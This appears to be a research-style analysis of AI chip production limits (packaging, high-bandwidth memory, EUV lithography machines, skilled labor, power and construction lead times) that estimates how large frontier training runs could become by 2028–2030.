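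The HBM ceiling, by contrast, is probably too low. HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and its makers also produce memory for phones and PCs. At SK Hynix, HBM brought in about 40% of DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Given time and equipment, a memory maker can presumably convert some of its other production to HBM, and the 90% figure doesn't account for this.

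Cost is unlikely to stop AI chip designers from buying more logic wafers. They spent an estimated $52 billion on chip components in 2025, only $7 billion of it on logic wafers, so doubling the price of every logic wafer would have raised the total by about 13%. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, costs roughly $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 or more, so its profit margin could absorb a much larger increase. Designers could therefore outbid other customers for wafers instead of waiting for new factories, which is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) treats logic as a softer constraint than the other two.

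### How the bottleneck moved

Packaging was the tightest input at first. The four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025, even though they were having more chips packaged.

The memory supply tightened as the packaging shortage eased. In 2024, the four designers took around two-thirds of the world's HBM, and Chinese companies bought much of the rest. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to China in December 2024 alone, just before US export controls closed that market. American designers took over the supply, and by the last quarter of 2025 they were using 97% of it.

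Better chips made the memory shortage worse. An H100 carries 80 GB of HBM and a B300, the upgraded Blackwell, carries 288 GB, so one B300 uses as much memory as 3.6 H100s. Nvidia doubled its use of CoWoS wafers between 2024 and 2025, from about 187,000 to 377,000, but its spending on HBM nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion. If designers had kept the H100's 80 GB, the same memory would have gone into many more accelerators. They added memory because it makes each chip more useful. The 2025 shortage therefore overstates how scarce memory would be if the goal were only to make more copies of an older design.

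### Shortages and expansion plans in 2026

Packaging capacity is tight again. On TSMC's earnings call of July 16, 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures come from analysts and TSMC's equipment suppliers.

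Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, relayed market talk that TSMC would produce at least 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027. 东方财富网's Chinese summary of the same news, *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), adds that TSMC had planned for 110,000 a month at the end of 2026 but will pass 130,000, and that optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), drawing on the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, reported a plan for 260,000 by 2028.

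| Year-end | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth in the year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | over 130,000 | 1.9× | 东方财富网 |
| 2027 | about 200,000, perhaps up to 260,000 | 1.5–2.0× | 东方财富网 |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3× or less | AsiaAI.FYI |

The later rows are targets and rumors, and the slowdown in 2028 may only mean that TSMC hasn't planned that far ahead. The target for 2026 rose by nearly a fifth before the year was over. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen, so TSMC can still change its output for late 2027. The table also leaves out packaging capacity at Intel and at specialist firms such as Amkor, which AI chip designers have started to consider.

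Larger packages take up more of each CoWoS wafer, so wafer capacity can double without doubling the number of accelerators. The price of CoWoS matters little by comparison. TSMC is reportedly considering a 20% increase (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*), which would add only about 3% to chip designers' component costs at 2025 volumes.

Logic wafers are no longer easy to get. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was short of 3 nm and 2 nm capacity as well as packaging. Nvidia and Apple held most of the allocation, and Amazon's chip division had obtained more 3 nm capacity. AI chip designers are now competing with phone makers for wafers, as the calculation above assumes, but there is little sign yet that they can take them all.

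The memory shortage is expected to last the longest. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI reported that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. Buyers don't usually finance their suppliers' factories, so these customers must have expected the shortage to last for years.

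In December 2025, a Micron executive called the memory shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and Epoch AI found that AI demand raised prices across all of these industries in 2025. This is what one would expect if memory makers are already diverting output to AI.

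Broadcom's revenue forecast suggests that component shortages have not stopped sales from growing rapidly. The company told investors to expect $58 billion of AI revenue in its 2026 fiscal year, nearly 2.9 times the year before, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of its earnings call. That figure includes networking equipment, and higher prices can also raise revenue. Broadcom also makes accelerators for OpenAI and Meta, which are not among the four designers in the component data.

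### What the plans add up to

The packaging plans allow a rough estimate of how far expanding capacity could raise output by 2028. The estimate assumes that accelerators stay as they were in 2025, that output rises in proportion to CoWoS capacity, and that TSMC reaches 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, 200,000 at the end of 2027 and 260,000 at the end of 2028.

Capacity averaged about 54,000 wafers a month in 2025, when sales came to 13.5 million H100-equivalents. It would average 100,000 in 2026, 165,000 in 2027 and 230,000 in 2028, and sales would then be about 25 million, 41 million and 58 million H100-equivalents. With the 20.2 million from before 2026, the world stock would be about 145 million at the end of 2028.

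That is what a training run with 1,000 times Grok 4's compute would need, so it would take every AI chip in the world. A hundredfold run would take a tenth of them. OpenAI already used an estimated 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. On these numbers, a developer with that share in 2028 could do the hundredfold run without better chips, but it would have to stop nearly everything else for 100 days.

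The estimate assumes that the supply of the other two inputs, logic wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), keeps up. Logic probably could, since 4.3 times the 2025 consumption would be 1.6 million wafers a year, or 43% of the advanced wafers made in 2025. Memory is the bigger risk, because HBM output would also have to reach 4.3 times its 2025 level, growing about 1.6-fold a year for three years. This is plausible, since the HBM market nearly doubled in value in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion, but no published HBM targets are comparable to those for CoWoS. If memory supply limited production growth to 30% a year, the world stock would be about 90 million at the end of 2028. The hundredfold run would then need 16% of that stock, and the thousandfold run would be impossible by that date.

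Better chips matter more for a thousandfold increase than for a hundredfold one. If sales of computing power keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the stock will reach about 350 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, and a thousandfold training run will need about 40% of it. With the same packaging plans, that growth would require computing power per CoWoS wafer to rise by a factor of a little over 1.5 a year. It rose by a factor of nearly 1.5 in 2025, so chips would have to keep improving at about that pace or slightly faster.

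There are no plans beyond 2028 that could be added up to estimate production. Current shortages only mean that orders have grown faster than factories at today's prices, so they can't be used to estimate later production either. CoWoS packaging looked like a hard limit in early 2025, but by the end of 2026 TSMC will have about nine times the capacity it had three years earlier. A forecast that held capacity at its 2023 level would have badly underestimated production.

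But packaging started from a very small base, and most of its customers were AI companies. Advanced logic is a much larger industry, and AI has grown within it by taking a bigger share. In 2025 the four designers' use of logic wafers grew 2.2 times, while total supply grew 1.5 times. If both rates continued, AI would use half of the world's advanced logic by about 2030 and all of it by about 2032. After that, the supply of AI wafers could grow no faster than chipmakers can build fabs.

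## Models of how far chip factories could expand

Chipmakers' published plans extend only to about 2028, so estimates of later supply come from models. Each model calculates how many chips could be made given limits on something the industry can't expand quickly, such as lithography machines or trained workers. The resulting maximums differ by several orders of magnitude.

### The EUV calculation

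Dylan Patel, who heads the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described the simplest model in March 2026 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In it, the supply of ASML's EUV machines becomes the tightest limit on AI chips by 2028 or 2029. The calculation has four steps:

1. One gigawatt of data center capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 logic wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory.
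2. Each 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes a year.
4. A gigawatt of chips therefore takes 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines working for a year, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

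Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to add 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 a year by 2030, for a total of around 700. At 3.5 machines for each gigawatt made per year, 700 machines could produce 200 GW of new AI chips annually. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, which would take about a quarter of that output.

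Converting gigawatts into FLOP requires choosing a chip. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs 1,700 watts at peak, including its share of the power for servers, network and cooling. At that rate, 200 GW would run about 118 million H100s. If all of them were used for one training run for 100 days at 40% utilization, they would perform 4.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 800 times Grok 4's training compute.

But EUV machines limit the supply of silicon rather than power, and on Patel's figures 200 GW of Rubin chips would use 12.2 million logic wafers a year. In 2025 the four largest designers got about 35 H100-equivalents from each logic wafer (13.5 million from 383,000 wafers). At that ratio, 12.2 million wafers would yield about 430 million H100-equivalents, 3.6 times as many as the conversion by power gives. The two wafer counts may cover different chips, which would explain part of the gap, since a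 Rubin data center also needs processors and networking chips made at 3 nm. Still, 430 million H100-equivalents would need almost 700 GW at New Carlisle's 1.6 kilowatts each, so if chips stopped improving, electricity would probably run short before EUV machines did.

### ASML's plans

ASML plans to expand faster than Patel forecasts. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 low-NA EUV machines, the standard type. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% in 2028, which would bring output to about 85 and then 110. ASML would then pass Patel's 2030 figure in 2028. In October, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), the company no longer expected its planned supply to meet demand in 2027 or 2028 and was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028.

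The extra machines raise the ceiling only modestly, because most of the machines available in 2030 either exist already or appear in both forecasts. If ASML builds 110 a year from 2028 on, the total in 2030 will be about 755, enough for 216 GW a year. If output keeps growing 30% a year, the total will be about 865, enough for 247 GW. But Patel counts machines delivered during 2030 as if they had worked all year. Without that year's deliveries, Patel's forecast gives about 173 GW, and ASML's plans give between 184 and 194 GW. The two corrections roughly cancel, so 200 GW is a reasonable figure for 2030 if each machine's speed stays the same.

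That speed will probably increase. Patel left improvements out for simplicity, but noted that the power of the machines' light source is rising from 500 watts to 1,000. Chipmakers can also upgrade machines they already own. ASML (2026) attributed unexpectedly high service and upgrade revenue in the second quarter to customers who wanted more output from installed machines. If the average machine became 50% faster by 2030, the ceiling would rise to 300 GW. Wafers with more EUV layers will use up some of this gain, though, because they take more machine time. In a video on its first-quarter results, ASML (2026) said that makers of both memory and advanced logic were increasing their use of EUV.

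Patel says ASML doesn't build twice as many machines partly for technical reasons. Each machine has four main parts (the light source, the optics and two moving stages), each with its own supply chain. The German firm Zeiss makes the optics, about 18 precisely shaped mirrors per machine, with a specialized workforce that Patel guesses is under a thousand people. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

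Suppliers also didn't believe the demand forecasts, but this has changed quickly. In October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect 2026 sales to fall below 2025 sales. A year later it expected sales of €44–45 billion. That is already the low end of the range it had given for 2030, which Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary* (2025) lists as €44–60 billion. Sales also rise with prices and upgrades, so they don't directly measure how many machines ASML sells. But its outlook changed so much in one year that its sales are hard to forecast five years ahead.

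ASML also has some room to grow. Hsiao (2026) reported in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* that its two 30% capacity increases need no new cleanrooms. To expand further, ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers are already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

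Money is only a weak limit on how fast chip factories can expand. By Patel's figures, the 3.5 machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion and last for many years, while the gigawatt itself costs roughly $50 billion. Buyers could pay several times the current price for faster delivery, but each further increase in speed would probably cost more than the last. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents this with an adjustment cost that rises with the fourth power of the pace of expansion. Doubling the pace multiplies that cost by 16, compared with 4 for ordinary capital such as buildings. The exponent is an assumption based on the supply chain's complexity, not a measurement.

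### New fabs and old ones

Chipmakers also need fabs to house the EUV machines. Patel's ceiling of 12.2 million logic wafers a year is 3.2 times the world's advanced supply in 2025, so reaching it in five years would require supply to grow about 26% a year. TSMC's total wafer capacity grew 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its capital spending grew 15% a year. From that record, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that capacity could grow 27% a year if TSMC raised its spending by 50% a year. Reaching Patel's ceiling would therefore require chipmakers to build fabs about as fast as they could in a sustained spending boom.

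Chipmakers have reasons to hold back on new fabs, which take years to build, cost a great deal and may open just as demand falls. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that chipmakers remember overbuilding in response to inflated demand. It also quotes Wei, TSMC's chief executive, as saying that the company's wafer supply, more than power, is the bottleneck.

Chipmakers could also get around a shortage of EUV machines by using older fabs. Dwarkesh Patel suggested making AI chips at 7 nm, which older DUV lithography machines can do. At 16-bit precision, Nvidia's 7 nm A100 is about a third as fast as a B100, and some of that gap comes from chip design rather than the manufacturing process. Dylan Patel agreed that buyers might do this if they became desperate enough for compute, but thought the comparison understated the newer chips' advantage. Newer systems also move data faster within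 and between chips. For some models, Blackwell serves users about 20 times faster than Hopper, even though the two use closely related processes.

That example is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because it concerns serving users, not training. Also, if two chips made on nearly the same process can differ by a factor of 20, much of the difference must come from things other than the process. Patel accepted that designers could bring some of those other improvements to 7 nm chips. Older fabs could add real capacity, but their chips would use more power and need more links between them to do the same work.

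### The limit from skilled labor

Fabs and their suppliers need engineers and technicians who take years to train. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025) examines how far this could limit growth over a decade. It considers a significant expansion over current production plausible, but finds that, because skilled labor is a bottleneck, manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to produce a cumulative compute capacity of more than 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034.

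That total of 10³⁶ FLOP covers everything the world's AI chips could compute over several years, far more than any single run would get. But even a millionth of it would be enough for two runs 1,000 times larger than Grok 4's, each of which would take 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

At peak 16-bit speed, one H100 performs about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Reaching 10³⁶ FLOP in nine years would take about 3.5 trillion H100s running continuously, around 170,000 times as many H100-equivalents as the industry had sold through 2025. The result serves its purpose of making some extreme scenarios less likely. It doesn't imply that the workforce could support anything close to 10³⁶ FLOP, or establish whether a limited supply of workers would prevent a thousandfold or even a hundredfold increase.

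More direct evidence on labor comes mainly from the United States. The Edge Singapore reported a projected shortage of up to 157,000 skilled workers by 2030, which could delay the dozen chipmaking and packaging facilities that TSMC plans in Arizona. CSET's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* finds that the problem for many fab jobs is often a lack of job-specific skills and difficulty keeping workers in demanding conditions, rather than formal education alone. Higher pay and on-the-job training can help with both. Since most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, an American shortage affects where new fabs are built as well as how many.

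An older argument shows how easily such limits can look too tight in hindsight. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued that an order of about 10 million chips would require TSMC to build new fabs, which would take three to five years, and that an order of about a billion would require more engineers, toolmakers and power plants worldwide. The industry then sold 13.5 million H100-equivalents in 2025 alone, partly by taking a larger share of the world's advanced wafers. The thousandfold run, at 145 million H100-equivalents, falls between the essay's two cases, but there is now less spare wafer capacity to shift to AI chips.

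### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, the most detailed one publicly available, accounts for wafers, packaging and memory. Epoch estimated that by 2030 a single developer could devote between 20 million and 400 million H100-equivalents to training, with a median of 100 million. The median would support a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 1,800 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

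To work out how much of the published result depends on better chips, I recalculate it from the other inputs without chip improvement and compare the two. The middle column below gives Epoch AI's ranges, and the last column starts from their geometric midpoints. For output per wafer, I use the 2024 figure of about 28 H100-equivalents, which follows from the sales and wafer estimates in the previous section.

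| Step | Epoch AI's assumption | Result without better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers produced by 2030 | 10–37 million | 19 million |
| Wafers for data center GPUs | about 20% | 3.8 million |
| H100-equivalents in the world | | 108 million |
| One developer's share | 10–40% | 22 million |
| Part of that share available for training | about 80% | 17 million |

The published median is 100 million, so better chips account for a factor of about six. That is roughly 34% a year from 2024 to 2030, close to the historical rate. The method is rough because midpoints of uncertain ranges don't combine exactly, but the low and high ends imply similar factors of about four and six.

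If chips don't improve, the forecast gives 17 million H100-equivalents, enough for a 100-day training run with about 120 times Grok 4's compute. With better chips, it gives 100 million, enough for about 690 times Grok 4's compute in the same period. Epoch AI's median run is another 2.6 times larger, or 1,800 times Grok 4's compute, which would require a longer run or lower precision. At 40% utilization, it would take about 260 days at 16-bit precision or 130 days at 8-bit.

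Production has since grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. It expected the supply of advanced wafers to grow 5–20% a year, but by its later estimates supply grew about 50% in 2025. It expected production of GPU dies to grow 30–100% a year, but the four largest designers' use of logic wafers rose 120%. When it made those forecasts, TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, which would have meant about 87,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of this year. TSMC is now expected to exceed 130,000.

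If AI's use of logic wafers keeps up with TSMC's current packaging plans, AI will have used about 4 million wafers from the start of 2024 to the end of 2028. That is slightly more than the 2030 midpoint from Epoch AI's inputs, so wafer volume would be about two years ahead of the forecast.

Output per wafer rose about 1.25-fold in 2025, less than the 1.34-fold a year that the forecast implies, though one year is weak evidence. If the number of dies grew 30–100% a year and their performance improved 34%, total computing power would grow 1.7- to 2.7-fold a year. Sales have still grown about 2.5-fold, near the top of that range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites a similar Epoch AI figure for Nvidia alone, a doubling every 10 months, or 2.3-fold a year.

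People often quote forecasts of this kind without separating growth from more chips and growth from better ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that chip production trends and technical possibilities would allow training runs with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that would be 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 4,000 times Grok 4's compute. That figure is within Epoch AI's range, but it is not an estimate of what more factories alone could do.

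### Physical limits

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, sets human constraints aside and estimates how far chip production and chip technology could go before reaching physical limits. Forethought describes the paper as a rough note that it is less confident in than usual.

Energy limits how far production can grow. The note estimates that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and could perhaps use 100 times as much, or 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's total energy supply by a factor of about 3,000. Multiplying these gives a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Solar power from space would add about nine more.

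Chip technology is measured in FLOP per joule. Citing Epoch AI, Forethought estimates that the current type of chip could improve about 200-fold. A more distant bound is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. It allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes roughly ten erasures, so the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, more than six orders of magnitude above the roughly 10¹³ that today's chips reach. Reversible computing, a still speculative approach that avoids erasing bits, might exceed this limit.

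Physics therefore allows a thousandfold increase from building more chips alone. It is less clear that better chips of the current type could provide one, since a 200-fold improvement would exceed the 100-fold target but fall short of 1,000-fold if total power stayed the same. This reverses the usual view that production will reach its limit first and better technology will make up the difference. But Forethought's production figure is the number of chips that the available energy could run, and the note doesn't estimate how long it would take to build them.

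### Could AI build the factories?

Labor limits matter less if AI can do the work. Forethought describes a feedback loop in which AI and robots build more chips, which run more AI. AI systems could design fabs, diagnose defects and train technicians, and capable robots could do construction and maintenance. If the shortage is of trained people, as Negele and colleagues argue, such AI would relieve it much faster than universities could, because software can be copied.

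The reply is that much of the delay isn't caused by a lack of labor. A wafer takes months to pass through an advanced fab, and engineers have to run real wafers to find out which steps cause defects. Concrete has to cure, and new equipment has to run for weeks before its faults appear. Leading fabs already automate most routine production, so robots would mainly help with repairs and construction. Patel gives the precedent of EUV lithography, which ASML had working in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to get into mass production.

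These delays limit how soon the first extra factories can open, but not how many can be built at once. If a factory takes three years to build, robots building ten in parallel could finish them all in three years. Most machines that will make chips in 2030 have to be on order by about 2028, so AI could raise production a great deal in the 2030s while barely changing it by 2030. The delays are a strong objection to a sudden jump in supply, but a much weaker one to a thousandfold increase over ten or fifteen years.

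### Which assumptions matter most

Most of the large gap between Patel's ceiling and Epoch AI's forecast comes from how they divide up the chips. Patel assigns every EUV machine to AI and doesn't divide the output among developers. Epoch AI assigns a fifth of the wafers to AI, and a share of those to a single developer.

Suppose AI gets 50% of Patel's production figure for 2030, one developer gets 20% of AI's share, and 80% of that developer's chips are free for training. The table applies these percentages to both ways of converting 200 GW into H100-equivalents.

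| Estimate, with no chip improvement | For one training run | Size relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's 200 GW, converted by power | 9 million H100-equivalents | 65× |
| Epoch AI's 2024 inputs | 17 million | 120× |
| Patel's 200 GW, converted by wafers | 34 million | 240× |

With similar allocations, the models' estimates differ by no more than about a factor of two. The estimates in all three rows are near the hundredfold target and well short of the thousandfold one. The Patel rows include only one year's production, so a developer that kept its chips from 2029 could do a somewhat larger training run.

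Faster machines or more ambitious expansion by ASML would raise the figures in the Patel rows by perhaps 10–50%. Allocation matters much more. If AI took every EUV machine and one developer got 40% of the world's output, the wafer conversion would give 138 million H100-equivalents, or 950 times Grok 4. That would leave no new advanced chips for phones or PCs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also expresses doubt that investors would pay for a rapid thousandfold increase while the returns are so uncertain.

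Patel's remarks about how much production AI can still take from other products are hard to reconcile. Patel said that phones and PCs have almost no capacity left to give up, yet the 200 GW figure assumes all of it goes to AI. AI's small share of advanced logic wafers in 2025 suggests plenty of room, but the amount probably depends on the process. Dwarkesh Patel cited SemiAnalysis figures that give Nvidia about 70% of 3 nm capacity in 2027, so there may be little 3 nm capacity left to take by then. Most of the remaining capacity would be in 5 nm and older fabs, which can keep making today's chips but not the newest ones.

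## Projections of power, cost and construction time

Even if factories could make enough chips for a much larger training run, companies would still have to power, house and pay for them. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of chip supply came with a power projection, which can now be compared with what companies have built.

### The 2024 power projection

Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, the largest run of 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much. Epoch AI expected power to grow far less than that, for three reasons:

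- Chips would do 4 times as much arithmetic per watt, if they kept improving by about 1.28 times a year.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which gives 2 times as much arithmetic per watt.
- Runs would last 3 times as long, so the same work would need fewer chips at once.

Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 208 times 27 MW, or about 5.6 GW, which Epoch AI rounded to 6 GW.

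Only the first of the three depends on better chips, since the H100 can already use 8-bit numbers. Without that factor of 4, the run would need 5,000 ÷ 6 × 27 MW ≈ 22.5 GW. If developers also kept training at 16 bits, the run would need 45 GW.

The 2030 run would use 400 times Grok 4's compute, so the same calculation can be scaled to the 100-fold and 1,000-fold targets. The table assumes runs of about 216 days, three times as long as Llama's, so its 16-bit power figure for the 100-fold run is about half the 23 GW in the earlier 100-day example.

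| Size relative to Grok 4 | Chips 4 times as efficient, 8-bit | H100s, 8-bit | H100s, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 1.4 GW | 5.6 GW | 11 GW |
| 400× (Epoch AI's 2030 run) | 5.6 GW | 22.5 GW | 45 GW |
| 1,000× | 14 GW | 56 GW | 113 GW |

Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could reach 2 to 5 GW of power by 2030. For a run spread over many American sites, it started from the roughly 40 GW of capacity that US data centers had in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary computing, growing 8% a year, would use 60 GW and leave 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would get about 8 GW.

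With 8 GW, a developer could do the hundredfold run on H100s if it trained at 8 bits. The 400-fold run would fit within 8 GW only with better chips, and the thousandfold run would exceed that even with them. Better chips contribute only a factor of 4 to a 5,000-fold increase, about 16% on a logarithmic scale, but Epoch AI's 2030 run would far exceed the power limit without them.

The 8 GW estimate is sensitive to its inputs, because the 30 GW left for AI is the difference between two larger, uncertain numbers. If US capacity grew 20% a year instead of 15%, AI would have about 60 GW and the training run about 16 GW, enough for the thousandfold run on improved chips. Epoch AI's own range was 2 to 45 GW, and even 45 GW is too little for a thousandfold run on H100s.

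Epoch AI thought a developer could exceed this range by paying for new gas or solar plants, which could supply much more power within three to five years at about 40% of the cost of the GPUs. If chips didn't improve, the developer would have to buy four times as many GPUs as well as four times as much power.

In a 2025 update with EPRI, an American electricity research institute, Epoch AI raised the projection for the largest runs to 4–16 GW by 2030. It now expected the length of runs to grow only 10–20% a year, so more of the growth in compute would have to come from extra hardware. It also assumed that energy efficiency would keep improving by 26–40% a year, or 3.2 to 5.4 times over five years. Without that improvement, a 4 GW run would need 13 to 22 GW, and a 16 GW run 50 to 86 GW.

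### Power in place by late 2026

Developers have secured power faster than the 2024 projection required. At a constant growth rate, going from 27 MW in mid-2024 to 6 GW in 2030 would mean reaching 200 to 250 MW by the end of 2026. New Carlisle already has more than 1 GW for its computing hardware alone.

The largest planned site in Epoch AI's data is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling and other overheads. Two sites of that size could just about power the hundredfold run on H100s at 8 bits, and the thousandfold run would need 21. The five largest planned sites would together have about 9 GW of IT power, or roughly 11 to 13 GW in total, but they belong to different companies.

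Forecasts for the whole country have risen too. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, compared with 4–5% today. That range is 60% higher than in its earlier scenarios. The United States generated an average of 477 GW in 2023, so these shares equal about 43 to 81 GW, roughly 20 to 60 GW more than today. A single 22.5 GW training run would use all of that growth in the low scenario and more than a third of it in the high one. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State.

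Training runs have not kept pace with this construction. Nesov guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. Those would need around 43 MW, less than 4% of New Carlisle's total power, so power does not currently limit the size of known runs.

Better chips have also contributed to the growth in computing power at new sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven. Electrical power therefore grows by 0.7 doublings each time computing power doubles, so about 70% of the growth came from more power and 30% from more computation per watt. The split was the same in Pilz and colleagues' data on earlier supercomputers. The figures for the new sites are approximate because the two records can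 come from different sites.

Some of the plans for 2028 depend much more on better chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Its planned power is about 1.6 GW, or 2 GW with overheads, whereas 3.7 million actual H100s would need 6.3 GW. Hyperion's chips would have to be about three times as efficient as H100s, which is most of the fourfold gain by 2030 in the 2024 projection.

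That gain applies to 8-bit arithmetic. If Meta filled the site with Rubin chips, and Nesov is right that they run 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, the gain at 16 bits would be only about 1.5 times.

### Longer lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer to build. It expects investors to scale up about tenfold at a time, checking the returns on each step before paying for the next. The second phase of xAI's Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a cluster a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

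To see those returns, they have to wait for the hardware to arrive and for a model trained on it to reach customers. This lead time grows with the size of the project:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
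| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead time rises by four to five years as the cost of a cluster goes from $30 million to $300 billion, or about a year for each tenfold increase. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2 times a year. That trend would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a little under two tenfold increases, so an extra year for each would explain only about two of the five years of delay. The rest comes from letting the delays accumulate as the cluster grows.

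Much of the slope comes from the last row of the table, which now looks too pessimistic. At New Carlisle's cost of about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, $300 billion buys 6 million of them, less than half of what the industry sold in 2025. A developer who wanted that many would have to outbid other customers, but wouldn't have to wait for a new factory. Chipmakers also build factories for all their customers together, so part of the four to five years has often passed before any one developer places an order.

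Epoch AI was unsure of its headline estimate, a rise of about a year per tenfold increase. It also considered four months plausible, and gave eight months as the alternative. Better ways to predict a model's economic value might let investors commit before they see returns. Developers can apply for permits before they have the funding, and a government that treated AI as an emergency could pay to speed everything up. Epoch AI also limited the argument to a company's total stock of compute. A developer could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of that stock.

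The best-known counterexample is the original Colossus, which xAI built in 122 days when a project of that size normally took about two years. There have been others since. In Epoch AI's data, Colossus 2 went from no computing capacity in September 2025 to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents a little over a year later. Hyperion was one of Epoch AI's examples of a slow project, with completion expected in late 2029 or 2030, but the current estimate is 2028. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which its developer planned to expand to 1.2 GW by 2026, had 824 MW of IT power in November, or about 1.0 to 1.2 GW in total.

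These cases support Epoch AI's (2025) finding that a gigawatt-scale data center can take two years or less to build. But Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, so its figure excludes the time spent finding a site, securing power and raising money.

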